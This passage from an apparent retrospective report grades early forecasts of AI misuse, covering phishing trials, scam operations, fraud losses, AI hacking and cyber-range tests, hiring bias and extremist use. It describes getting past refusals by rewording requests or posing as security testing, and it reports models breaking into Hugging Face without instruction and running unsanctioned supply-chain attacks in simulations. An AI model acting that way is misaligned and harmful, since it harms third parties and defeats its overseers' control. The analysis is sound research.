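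The program copies the text of a website and sends it with a template to GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. The model returns a sales message that mentions what the business does. Because every message is different, a filter can't simply block a known text.

Much of the engineering dealt with other obstacles. AkiraBot imitates an ordinary person's browser, uses several CAPTCHA-solving services and sends its traffic through rented IP addresses. SentinelOne found a spam comment from 2023 that resembles the bot's templates, so the operator may have been spamming with fixed text before adding a model. The logs from January 2025 record about 80,000 successes and 11,000 failures, but there is no such record for the fixed text, so nobody can say how much the model helped. The number of website owners who paid is also unknown. OpenAI disabled the account key after SentinelOne shared its findings.

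AkiraBot's earliest files date from seven months after the February 2024 deadline for claim 11. Other spam appeared before the deadline, including the cryptocurrency promotions on Twitter in 2023 and the medical spam that OpenAI had caught by March 2022.

### How well machine-written phishing works

In two trials, overlapping teams emailed volunteers and counted how many clicked the link. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023) reports the first trial, and *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) reports the second.

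| Who wrote the email | Clicks in 2023 (112 people) | Clicks in 2024 (101 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Generic phishing, for comparison | 19–28% | 12% |
| Model alone | 30–44% | 54% |
| People using an expert method | 69–79% | 54% |
| Model and people together | 43–81% | 56% |

In the 2024 trial, a search program built on GPT-4o looked each person up online and wrote a profile, which was accurate and useful 88% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then wrote the email. Most models refused to write a "phishing email", but usually wrote one when asked only for an "email". A good phishing email and a good business email can be identical, so stricter refusals would also block honest users.

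The model seems to have caught up with human experts in about a year, but the second comparison gave it an advantage. The experts wrote one email about research jobs for their whole group, while the model wrote a separate one about each person's own work. An expert who researched every target might have done better, but that would have taken about 34 minutes per person. Each group had only about 25 people, so the margin of error is around 20 points either way. The trial shows that both kinds of email easily beat generic phishing, but not that they were equally good.

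The volunteers were also easier targets than most people, because they had signed up for what they thought were marketing emails and had told the researchers where they studied or worked. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), a survey study of which workplace details make a lure convincing, still describes earlier findings on the persuasiveness of such messages as mixed.

Models can also help defenders. Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 97% of 363 phishing emails and none of 18 legitimate ones. But 18 emails are too few to show that it rarely flags legitimate mail. A filter that wrongly flagged one legitimate email in ten would be useless on a busy mail server, yet it would still have about a 15% chance of getting all 18 right.

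### What cheaper writing is worth to a scammer

Brown and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that phishing was already popular with every kind of attacker because it took little money or effort, and expected language models to make it cheaper still. How much this matters depends on the scammer's other costs. The expected profit from one target is

profit = p × q × m − w − k

Here p is the chance that the target clicks, q is the chance that a click leads to a payment, and m is the size of the payment. The cost of researching and writing the message is w, and k is every other cost per target, such as buying accounts and laundering money.

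The inputs here are illustrative, and most come from the economic model by Heiding and colleagues, who took q from legitimate online marketing because nobody has a credible figure for fraud. With p at 54%, q at 2.35% and m at $136, the expected income is 0.54 × 0.0235 × 136, or $1.73 per target. If a person earning $5.47 an hour, an average Russian wage, spends half an hour on each email, the labor costs $2.74 per email. With a language model, each email costs 13 cents, which covers 4 cents of computing and one minute of that person's time.

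| Other costs per target (k) | Profit, written by hand | Profit, written by a model |
|---|---|---|
| $0.01 | −$1.02 | $1.58 |
| $1.00 | −$2.01 | $0.59 |
| $2.00 | −$3.01 | −$0.41 |

The model saves the scammer about $2.60 in every row, which turns a loss into a profit in the first two. In the third, the scammer would lose money even if writing were free.

The result depends heavily on the click rate. If only 5% of targets click, the expected income falls to 16 cents, and the profit in the first row shrinks to about 2 cents. Heiding and colleagues left out the time it takes to turn a click into money, and acknowledged that their profit estimates are probably too high. They estimated that building the tool would cost $16,120, so a fraudster with the middle value of q would have to target 10,213 people to break even.

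Cheaper writing saves almost nothing on ordinary spam, because half an hour spent writing one message for a million people costs less than a thousandth of a cent per person. The model let AkiraBot vary its messages, which may have got more of them past the filters. The 2018 report was therefore right to single out tailored phishing as the kind of fraud that cheap writing would change most.

### Romance and investment scams

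Long scams need far more writing. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) describes one type, romance-baiting, in which a fraudster befriends or courts somebody by text for weeks and then steers them towards a fake cryptocurrency platform. Criminal groups in Southeast Asia run much of this business from guarded compounds, using trafficked workers.

The researchers interviewed 145 people from inside these operations, including 115 low-level workers. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff only made first contact with victims and built trust. They then passed each victim to a manager, who took the money. In 2020, Trend Micro, UNICRI and Europol had imagined much the same division of labour, with a program in place of the junior staff.

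To test whether a model could do the junior staff's job, the researchers had 22 volunteers chat for a week with two partners, a human and a model, both presented as human. The volunteers trusted the model more and complied with its requests 46% of the time, compared with 18% for the human operator. Three widely used safety filters flagged none of the romance-baiting conversations, probably because befriending someone looks harmless. The trial was small, and agreeing to a request in a study is much easier than handing over savings, but the result is direct evidence for the ability that claim 2 depends on.

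Actual scammers have used models less ambitiously. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) describes networks that probably operated from Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria and used ChatGPT mostly to translate and write messages. One scam centre in Myanmar also used it to organise schedules and assign desks and dormitory places. A Cambodian group invited Americans into WhatsApp chats where half a dozen supposed investors discussed their trades. The scammers had made up the whole conversation and translated it from Chinese all at once.

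Another Cambodian group pasted what appeared to be victims' messages into ChatGPT and asked it to reply in character. This is the closest of these cases to claim 2, although a person still copied each message between the victim and the model. Gressel and colleagues suggest that the syndicates may feel little pressure to automate because their current methods are highly profitable. Forced labour may also slow automation, since an operation that barely pays its workers saves less by replacing them.

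These cases are also good evidence for claim 14, because translating a message with ChatGPT takes no programming and hardly any practice. More skilled groups used it for much the same purpose. OpenAI banned Chinese-speaking operators who were drafting phishing emails in several languages and left implausible contact details in the signatures.

### Cloned voices and faked video

The GPT-2 and GPT-3 papers covered text, so fraud that depends on a cloned voice or a faked video doesn't count for or against their predictions. Brundage and colleagues looked at AI more broadly and suggested in 2018 that a chatbot might eventually pass for another person in a video chat.

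The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which compiles complaints to the bureau's internet crime centre, describes several such frauds. Victims reported losing more than $5 million in 2025 to "distress" scams, in which a caller imitates a relative in trouble, sometimes with a cloned voice. Fake investment clubs show AI-generated videos of celebrities and chief executives. Some job applicants disguise their voices in online interviews, usually to get into a company's network. They give themselves away when the sound of a cough doesn't match the video.

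Many frauds combine text with voice or video. Workers in the scam compounds build a relationship with the victim by text, and use face-swapping software or a human stand-in for occasional video calls. A loss from such a scam can't be divided neatly between the text and the video.

### Official losses in 2025

The FBI received just over a million complaints in 2025, with losses of $20.9 billion. For the first time it also counted complaints that mentioned AI. There were 22,364, with losses of $893 million.

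| Type of crime | Losses, 2023 | Losses, 2025 | AI-related losses, 2025 | AI-related share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $4.57 billion | $8.65 billion | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $2.95 billion | $3.05 billion | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Romance and confidence scams | $653 million | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Government impersonation | $394 million | $798 million | $7 million | 0.9% |
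| All internet crime | $12.5 billion | $20.9 billion | $893 million | 4.3% |

(In business email compromise, a fraudster poses as a boss or supplier to get a company to send money.)

The AI figures probably miss some cases, because most victims can't tell whether a model wrote the messages. They may also overstate the harm from language models, because they include cloned voices and faked video. The FBI's label covers any complaint with "AI-related information", which could include a scam that merely advertised an AI trading product. Some victims would have lost their money to a human writer anyway. The $893 million is evidence that AI-assisted fraud is common and costly, but it doesn't measure the damage done by language models.

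The overall trend in reported losses isn't much help in judging the effect of language models either. Losses grew from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $10.3 billion in 2022, or about 57% a year, and ChatGPT came out only in the last weeks of that period. From 2022 to 2025 they grew by about 27% a year. Models may still have had an effect, since growth might have slowed more without them, but the faster growth before ChatGPT makes it hard to attribute the whole rise to AI.

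The Consumer Federation of America produced a larger estimate by adjusting the FBI's data for unreported crimes. *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes in 2025* (beSpacific, 2026) gives the federation's figures as $148.2 billion for all online crime and $6.3 billion for AI-enabled fraud. Both are about seven times the FBI's numbers, so the AI fraud figure seems to be the FBI's scaled up, not a separate measurement.

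Grading claim 1 requires a different kind of figure, the share of all phishing that is tailored. *Spear Phishing With Large Language Models* (2023) cites a finding by the security company Darktrace that "novel social engineering attacks" on its customers rose by 135% between January and February 2023. Darktrace attributed the rise to ChatGPT, but one month at one company is weak evidence, and a novel attack isn't necessarily a tailored one. A rough substitute is the ratio of business email compromise complaints to phishing and spoofing complaints received by the FBI, which rose from about 7 per 100 in 2023 to 13 per 100 in 2025. Most of that change came from a fall in phishing complaints, from 298,878 to 191,561, and people may simply have stopped bothering to report ordinary phishing.

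### ChatGPT as a scam detector

People also use ChatGPT to protect themselves from scams, for instance by asking about a suspicious text message. OpenAI estimates that they do this millions of times a month, and that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as they use it to commit them.

If that is roughly right, people commonly use ChatGPT to check for scams, but this doesn't show that it prevents three times as much fraud as it causes. A person who checks a message mainly protects themselves, whereas a scammer can send one generated message to thousands of people. OpenAI also doesn't say how many users followed the advice, or how many would have fallen for the scam without it.

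The count of harmful uses is the less reliable half of the ratio. Someone asking for help with a scam often just asks for a translation, so OpenAI must miss some of these requests, and each one it misses makes the ratio look better. "Up to" also means that three is the top of a range, and OpenAI doesn't give the bottom. The figure excludes fraudsters who use other companies' models or run one on their own computers.

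### Grades for the fraud claims

All five claims are about adoption, so none requires proof of financial loss. The cutoff was February 2024 for claims 9 and 11, and February 2023 for the tools behind claims 1 and 2.

| No. | Claim | Grade | Deciding evidence | How another grader could differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tailored phishing becomes more common relative to generic phishing | Cannot be judged | Models made tailoring cheap, but no source measures the tailored share | "Partly borne out", on the strength of the FBI's complaint counts |
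| 2 | Chatbots win victims' trust through long conversations | Partly borne out | Scammers had ChatGPT write replies in character, but people still ran the conversations | "Borne out", if a person may carry the messages; "borne out late", if ChatGPT in early 2023 wasn't yet good enough |
| 9 | People impersonate others online | Borne out late | Scam networks that OpenAI banned in 2025 | "Borne out", since some of the compound workers interviewed from 2022 onwards may have used models before the limit |
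| 11 | People automate spam and phishing | Borne out | The Twitter accounts of 2023 | "Borne out late", if phishing as well as spam had to appear by the limit |
| 14 | An easy public interface lets unskilled people misuse models | Borne out | Scam workers' use of ChatGPT for translation and messages | Little room, although many of these workers had scripts and training |

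## Hacking and malware

Language models can write code, which makes them useful for breaking into computers. The 2018 report forecast automated hacking, but by other kinds of AI, and OpenAI's papers on GPT-2 and GPT-3 did not include malicious code in their lists of misuses.

### A forecast about other kinds of AI

Brundage and colleagues extended their argument about phishing to hacking, which also depends on skilled labour that software might replace. They cited a survey in which 82% of decision-makers in eight countries reported a shortage of security skills.

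They expected this software to come from two lines of research, fuzzing and reinforcement learning. In fuzzing, a tester feeds a program huge numbers of varied inputs until one makes it misbehave. In one of their scenarios, a neural network steers this search towards promising states of the program, much as AlphaGo picks out promising positions in Go. In reinforcement learning, a system improves by trial and error against a score. This method seemed to suit hacking because an attacker often finds out quickly whether an attempt worked.

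The best public demonstration so far was a 2016 contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which programs attacked one another while defending themselves. The winner did poorly against human experts. Brundage and colleagues expected rapid improvement, but thought AI tools might not outperform people "for some time".

### Code completion as a benefit

Solaiman and colleagues counted code completion only as a benefit. In their three tiers of misusers, they treated programming as a skill the attacker already had, and did not consider that a model might supply that skill to someone who lacked it.

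The GPT-3 paper came a little closer. It warned about any harmful activity that relies on generating text. A generous grader could include writing malware, since code is text, but all six of the paper's examples were prose. OpenAI's researchers monitored forums where people discussed distributing malware, yet the paper mentions malware only as something that a phishing email delivers. Under the stricter coverage rule used here, code writing as a route to misuse is *absent* from both OpenAI papers. Trend Micro, UNICRI and Europol did foresee it in 2020 (claim 23).

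OpenAI's authors must have known about automated hacking, since two of them had also worked on the 2018 report. More likely, the documents started from different questions. The 2018 report examined which parts of an attacker's job a machine might take over, and finding software flaws is an obvious part of that job. In 2019 and 2020 OpenAI examined what people could do with a particular model's output, and the output that most impressed people was news articles.

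The models were also very bad at programming. GitHub, a site where programmers share code, was the fourth-largest source of GPT-2's training text, but GPT-2 was still not a useful programmer. OpenAI later tested GPT-3 on 164 short programming problems, and it solved none. Leaving malware out of the GPT-3 paper was therefore reasonable as a description of the model in May 2020, but it was a mistake as a forecast, because the paper did look ahead to more reliable models when it discussed prose.

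OpenAI corrected this in July 2021, 14 months after the GPT-3 paper. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced Codex, a GPT model with extra training on public code, which solved 28.8% of the same 164 problems at the first attempt. The paper considered the risks that users would trust insecure code and that criminals would use the model to write malware. It concluded that Codex did not yet make malware much easier to produce, but that stronger models would probably need further study. The delay in assessing code probably did little damage, as no attacker is known to have made good use of GPT-3's code in the meantime.

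By 2026 hacking had its own risk category. OpenAI rates a model "Critical" if, for example, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal.

### The first criminals and states

The first public evidence of criminal use appeared just before the 2018 report's five-year period ended. In January 2023 the security company Check Point published *OpwnAI*, which described people on hacking forums sharing tools they had made with ChatGPT. One said their file-encrypting script was the first they had ever written. The tools were basic, and Check Point did not identify any victims.

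OpenAI and Microsoft confirmed state use a year later, in February 2024, when they announced that they had closed accounts belonging to five groups linked to China, Iran, North Korea and Russia. The groups had mostly used the models to look up public information, translate documents and fix or write simple code. OpenAI thought its models gave them only a small advantage over tools they already had.

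The uplift looked larger in Anthropic's misuse report of August 2025. One criminal used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and government bodies, and threatened to publish it. Claude helped with the break-ins, then analysed the stolen financial records to suggest how much to demand. Some demands exceeded $500,000. In 2018 Brundage and colleagues had imagined criminals using machine learning to estimate what a victim would pay, although they expected criminals to do this when choosing victims, not after robbing them.

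The same Anthropic report described someone who charged $400 to $1,200 for ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay. The seller apparently couldn't have built the important parts without Claude.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, published by Anthropic in November 2025, attributes a campaign detected that September to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a small number of them. They got Claude to take part by presenting the work as legitimate security testing. According to Anthropic, Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, including looking for weaknesses and writing code to exploit them, while people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions per target.

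Outside researchers objected that Anthropic didn't publish the technical traces that would let other companies check for the same attackers. They also pointed out that the group relied mostly on ordinary, freely available hacking tools and that only a few of its roughly 30 attempts succeeded. In Ars Technica's coverage (2025), the security specialist Dan Tentler doubted that attackers could get these models to do things nobody else could. Anthropic also corrected its first account, which had greatly overstated how fast Claude sent requests.

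The figure of 80% to 90% is hard to interpret because Anthropic didn't explain how it measured a share of the work. If it means a share of staff time, the same team can attack five times as many targets when people do 20% of the original work, and ten times as many when they do 10%. But this assumes that nobody has to check the model's work, and here somebody did, because Claude sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as a secret discovery. The GPT-3 paper had predicted this need for human checking.

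The objections are good reasons to distrust the exact figure, but weaker reasons to doubt that a state-backed group used Claude to run much of a real intrusion. That would be enough to confirm the 2018 forecast. However, the company that supplied the model is the main source, and it had an interest in appearing vigilant and technically advanced.

Later reports haven't settled the matter. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by the consultancy Booz Allen, repeats Anthropic's account without mentioning the doubts about it. It adds that suspected Chinese attackers had reportedly used autonomous tools against several government bodies in an Asian country by mid-August 2026. The report also urges the United States to speed up its own work on AI for attack and defence.

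### The Security Institute's simulated networks

Tests can show a model's hacking ability more clearly than investigations of real attacks can. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds cyber ranges, simulated company networks for a model to break into. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected organisations, became the first model to complete an AISI range called The Last Ones. The range was small and weakly defended, and its designers had left a way in.

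AISI spent five months on a harder range, Zero Energy, with help from the security company SpecterOps. The range imitates a company that does sensitive research. It follows much of the standard advice on defence and has no deliberately planted route for an attacker. The model started with access to the network but no passwords, and AISI gave it no help beyond its objective, which was to take administrative control of the research systems.

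AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) gives the counts.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
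| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. After twelve successes in a row, its success rate is clearly high, but it may not be 100%. A model that succeeds 78% of the time would have about a 5% chance of twelve straight successes (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05). AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the range to last much longer.

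Besides running existing tools, the models formed hypotheses about how the defences worked, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, which AISI hadn't seen on its earlier ranges. This is close to the adaptive hacking that Brundage and colleagues described in 2018, though they hadn't considered that this kind of AI might do it.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) draws on AISI's technical report to describe ways real networks differ from Zero Energy. The right-hand column below is a judgement about how each difference affects the result.

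| Test condition | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| The models' safeguards against hacking were off | Easier than with the public versions |
| Automated protection ran, but no person or AI responded to alarms | Easier, especially for an attack lasting many hours |
| Some Windows protections were off because they clashed with the simulation | Easier |
| Software updates dated from before September 2026 | Easier than a fully updated network |
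| An error in the router's setup let the models reach internal systems directly | Easier, because they could skip a stage |
| The goal was one administrator's password record | Easier than stealing data or causing damage unnoticed |
| The network was small, with no cloud services, real users or old equipment | Unclear, since there was less to search but also less to exploit |

The result shows that the models can find and complete a long attack without a person directing them. It doesn't show that they could break into any well-run company, because most of the test conditions helped them. AISI also didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker, so the test provides little evidence about how useful they would be to criminals.

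Another evaluator's results for GPT-6 Astra were more mixed. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 63% of "Easy" tasks on real software and hardware, 30% of "Medium" ones, 39% of "Hard" ones and none of the "Elite" ones. GPT-5.6 Sol solved between 14% and 17% of the tasks in each of the first three groups. GPT-6 Astra did better on Hard tasks than on Medium ones, so the labels don't reliably predict which tasks a model will fail.

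Progress over the year was fast on other tests too. *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026) describes ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model has to turn a known flaw in real software into a working attack. In results published in May, Mythos Preview solved 157, or about 17%, and GPT-5.5 solved 120. Most other models solved fewer than 15.

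### From tests to damage

None of these test results is a harm, because a model that breaks into a simulated company has no victim. A high score also doesn't measure how many criminals have access to the model or what they would do with it. But in July 2026, a test itself produced a victim. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI models trying to solve difficult test tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had directed them to attack it.

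The 2018 report covered only deliberate attacks, so this kind of harm was *excluded by scope*. It is *absent* from the OpenAI papers of 2019 and 2020. By 2026 the capability was less surprising. Barry argues in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* that expert assessments and benchmarks had already suggested that leading models could carry out such an attack, but that doesn't explain why a model would attack without instructions. AISI later studied this behaviour in fully simulated tests, and its *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that the model attempted unauthorised attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models.

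Brundage and colleagues expected AI to make attacks harder to trace, and pointed out that investigators might be unable to tell AI from human labour or simple automation. Hugging Face had trouble tracing an attack, but for less than a week. The company announced on 16 July that an AI agent had attacked it but didn't know which model was responsible, and OpenAI identified its own on 21 July.

A much larger case shows why the second problem is harder. In late October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The Record (2026) reported that the FBI blamed North Korea. According to Futurism (2026), Binance's own investigation found months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool.

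In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), the security executive Ori Segal argued that the only new element in the theft was an AI tool that belonged to Binance. On this reading, the attackers exploited that tool and didn't need any AI of their own.

Whether the theft is labeled AI-related makes a large difference to any estimate of the damage, because it was about seven times as large as all the AI-related losses reported to the FBI in 2025. The attackers had also spent months getting in and might have found another route, so the full $6.3 billion can't be attributed to AI, even if the tool was essential to the method they used.

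The 2018 report deserves some credit for foresight here because it predicted more attacks exploiting weaknesses in AI systems that defenders had installed. It got the general category right, but its examples were things like altered road signs that confuse a driverless car. The report would not have helped a company work out what to look for in an AI tool with access to its systems.

### Grades in 2023 and in 2026

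The 2018 forecasts look very different at the two dates.

| Forecast by Brundage and colleagues | Grade in February 2023 | Grade in December 2026 | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers automate the search for software flaws | Cannot be judged | Borne out late | Anthropic observed Claude looking for flaws in real targets in 2025 |
| Attackers automate the break-in itself | Not borne out | Borne out late | The extortion and espionage cases of 2025 |
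| Criminals automate the business side, such as negotiating ransoms | Not borne out | Partly borne out | Claude helped set ransom demands, but there is no good evidence that it ran the negotiations |

In February 2023 a grader could have cited a few scripts on criminal forums and some academic experiments. The programs in DARPA's contest had automated attack and defence, but on a simplified system built for the contest. ChatGPT could write short scripts but couldn't carry out an intrusion from start to finish. Intelligence agencies might have had something better, which is why the first row is marked "cannot be judged".

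The change came mostly from coding models. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, a month after the forecasts' deadline, and developers then learned to run such models as agents, which use tools, look at the results and decide what to do next. The 2018 forecasts were right about the work that AI would take over but wrong about the technique. Under the ten-year horizon that one author mentioned to the press, the first two forecasts would have come true on time.

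The first two rows make up claim 3. This section also covers claim 15, which has no deadline, and claims 23 and 24, which had to come true by late 2025.

| No. | Claim | Grade | Deciding evidence | How another grader could differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Criminals and states use AI to automate hacking, including the search for software flaws | Borne out late | Claude's part in the extortion and espionage campaigns of 2025 | "Borne out", if the contest programs of 2016 count as working tools |
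| 15 | Using a language model takes less skill and fewer resources | Borne out | ChatGPT users need only type a request, whereas GPT-2 took technical skill to set up | Little room, although training a leading model has become far more expensive |
| 23 | People with little skill attack others with generated code | Partly borne out | The forum scripts of 2022 and the ransomware seller of 2025, but neither case has a confirmed victim | "Borne out", if selling a working weapon is enough |
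| 24 | Criminals sell AI-enabled services to other criminals | Borne out | WormGPT, a chatbot sold to criminals from 2023, and the ransomware of 2025 | "Partly borne out", if the buyer has to receive an AI service and not just a product made with AI |

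## Bias, extremist text, copied training data and energy use

Four of the early claims concern biased output (claim 21), extremist text (claim 17), copied training data (claim 7) and energy use (claim 22).

### How OpenAI measured bias in GPT-3

Besides finding that GPT-3 linked 83% of occupations with men, OpenAI's researchers measured how strong the link was. They compared the probability the model gave to male and female words after openings such as "The detective was a", then added an adjective. For a typical occupation, a male word was about three times as likely as a female one in the plain sentence, and about eight and a half times as likely when the detective was "competent". With "incompetent", the ratio went back to about three. (These ratios assume that the researchers used natural logarithms.)

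For race, they had seven sizes of the model continue openings such as "The Black man was very" 800 times each, and scored how positive or negative the accompanying words were. Words near "Asian" scored highest in three of the seven, and words near "Black" scored lowest in five. For religion, they found that "violent", "terrorism" and "terrorist" appeared more often with Islam than with other faiths.

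Counting words this way ignores what the sentences mean. A passage condemning slavery lowers the score for "Black" as much as an insult does, a problem the researchers acknowledged. The tests also didn't involve decisions about people. Later researchers had models act as recruiters to find out whether bias might keep someone from getting a job.

### Hiring audits

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) used a method that economists use to test human employers. They took about 6,000 real American job advertisements and invented pairs of applicants who differed only in name, one typical of White Americans and one of Black Americans. Fourteen models then said yes or no to a phone interview for each applicant. A similar test compared men with women.

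| Model | Favoured by race (percentage points) | Favoured by sex (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (2023) | White names, 2.12 | Men, 1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | No clear gap | Women, 5.80 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Black names, 1.04 | Women, 2.12 |
| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | No clear gap | No clear gap |

GPT-3.5 treated both applicants alike in 94% of the 24,024 pairs. It accepted only the White-named applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black-named one in 443, a difference of 510 pairs, or 2.12% of the total. That gap is slightly larger than the 1.6 points that an earlier experiment found among human recruiters at 108 large American companies.

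None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured White names. Llama-3.1-8B favoured Black names by 3.01 points, a much larger gap than any in the table's race test. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later rounds of training overcorrected and then moved towards neutrality. That is plausible, but their sample has only one model from 2023, GPT-3.5, so their evidence of how earlier models behaved comes entirely from it.

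Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked a different question in *Before a Human Reads the Name* and got a different result. They had five models estimate salaries for twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, covering two genders and six ethnic groups. On average, every model estimated higher salaries for the male versions, by between 0.98% and 2.82%, or about $590 to $1,690 a year on a $60,000 salary.

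One of the five was a DeepSeek model. DeepSeek's models therefore seem to favor women when choosing whom to interview and men when setting pay, though the two studies may have used different versions. Part of the salary gap came from wording, because the researchers described the men with words such as "decisive" and the women with words such as "empathetic", as people often do in real references. In a smaller test that gave both sexes the same descriptions, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the salary estimate in some models but not in others. Where that effect was clear, it accounted for between a third and three fifths of the gap.

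Other audits disagree just as much. According to Keita and colleagues, one study found that a GPT model scored women's résumés higher and Black men's lower. Another found that adding realistic details about the employer produced gaps of up to 12 points in favour of Black and female candidates, even with instructions not to discriminate. The models respond to an applicant's apparent race and gender, but which group they favour depends on the model, the question and the wording. An employer can't assume that a model that passed one audit will be fair in another task.

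All these applicants were fictional, so nobody lost a job or money. The closest thing to evidence of real harm is a lawsuit against Workday, which sells software for screening job applications. According to Gao and colleagues, a federal judge in California ruled in June 2026 that the company must face class-action claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black, female and older applicants. The judge did not find that Workday had discriminated. Even if the applicants win, someone would still have to show that a language model, rather than other screening software, caused the discrimination.

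Bias of one or two points is hard to prove because it only shows up across thousands of decisions, and a rejected applicant sees only one. An employer or a software company could test for it on real applications, but has little reason to publish a bad result.

### The Middlebury experiments

The Middlebury researchers tested GPT-2 as a propagandist with modest resources might use it. According to Solaiman and colleagues, the researchers collected four sets of extremist writing, including the manifestos of five white supremacist attackers and the speeches of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, and trained a separate copy of the model on each set. They had each copy complete the sentence "The greatest danger facing the world today is", fed the last line of the answer back in, and repeated this to get a longer text.

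They had no direct way to score ideology, so they checked whether the copies used the distinctive vocabulary of their sources and whether software could sort the results into four groups, which it mostly could. But the white supremacist copy had learned its sources' vocabulary without always expressing their views. One of its texts called for the destruction of Christianity, apparently because the manifesto of the Norwegian terrorist Anders Breivik sets out his opponents' arguments before attacking them.

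GPT-3 removed most of the work of producing extremist text. Training one copy of GPT-2 had taken 10 to 12 hours, and that copy could write only in the style of a manifesto. McGuffie and Newhouse (2020) reported in *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models* that GPT-3 needed only a few examples in the prompt. Asked neutrally about QAnon, an American conspiracy theory, it gave mostly accurate answers. After three examples written in the voice of a believer, it answered the same questions the way a believer would. It could also invent discussions in the style of Iron March, a defunct neo-Nazi forum, with several users urging one another on.

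The researchers worried most about fake forums, because people tend to radicalise in groups that seem large and friendly. They thought OpenAI's safeguards were strong, but warned that copycat models without them posed a significant risk of "large-scale online radicalization and recruitment". They didn't test whether the text would persuade anyone, and recommended a survey to find out.

### Extremist propaganda since 2020

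Models without effective safeguards have been available for anyone to download since at least 2023, so the condition in the Middlebury warning has been met. In 2024, Islamic State's branch in Khorasan, a region around Afghanistan, put out AI-generated news bulletins about attacks. Europol's *European Union Terrorism Situation and Trend Report 2026* (2026) describes extremists using chatbots to recruit people and spread propaganda in 2025.

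*Mapping Terrorist AI Use* (Wells, 2025), however, found little evidence of a surge in extremist material or of AI-made propaganda having more effect on its audience. AI content featured in only about 2% of posts on X by a range of British far-right groups and personalities in early 2025. The Khorasan bulletins didn't become a regular format.

Safeguards may explain some of this. Europol attributes the mildness of much AI-made material, which it calls "awful but lawful", to the way developers train their tools. But extremists share ways around those limits. Wells doubts that platforms could be removing AI-made propaganda while failing to remove the ordinary kind. Cost and difficulty aren't a good explanation either, because fraudsters have adopted the same technology much faster.

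*Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* (2026) argues that becoming a terrorist usually involves other people over a long time, and that readers ignore most of what they see online. Producing more text doesn't get a group more attention when everyone else is doing the same. Followers of jihadist groups who want religious authority may also not accept it from a machine.

A count such as the 2% figure could easily miss machine-written comments, because they look like any other comments. A large increase in propaganda would be hard to overlook, but people might not notice that half the members of a forum are fake.

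### Chatbots and attack planning

Extremists also ask chatbots for advice, a use that none of the 24 early claims covers. *“Tell me how to make a bomb”* (2026), by researchers at the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT) in The Hague, counts at least eleven extremist plots in Europe and North America that involved generative AI since the beginning of 2025. In *AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025*, Broekaert and Webber (2025) found that attackers used generative AI to learn about explosives and avoiding detection, to picture the planned attack and to refine their tactics.

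Some of these people went on to hurt others. A 16-year-old who stabbed people at a school in Pirkkala, Finland, in May 2025 had used AI to prepare for the attack and draft his manifesto. His case slightly supports the Middlebury researchers' focus on manifestos, although he wanted one document, not thousands. *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026) reports that Tech Against Terrorism found an al-Qaeda-aligned cell had researched bomb-making with ChatGPT before the deadly explosion in New Delhi in November 2025.

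An attacker may use a chatbot without needing it to carry out the attack. Wells reviewed three cases from early 2025, including Pirkkala, and found that the chatbots provided nothing the attackers would have struggled to get elsewhere. He also expected more such cases simply because many people now ask a chatbot where they once used a search engine. European figures don't suggest a jump in attackers' ability so far. Europol recorded 45 completed, failed or foiled terrorist attacks in the EU in 2025, down from 58 the year before, and the most common method was stabbing.

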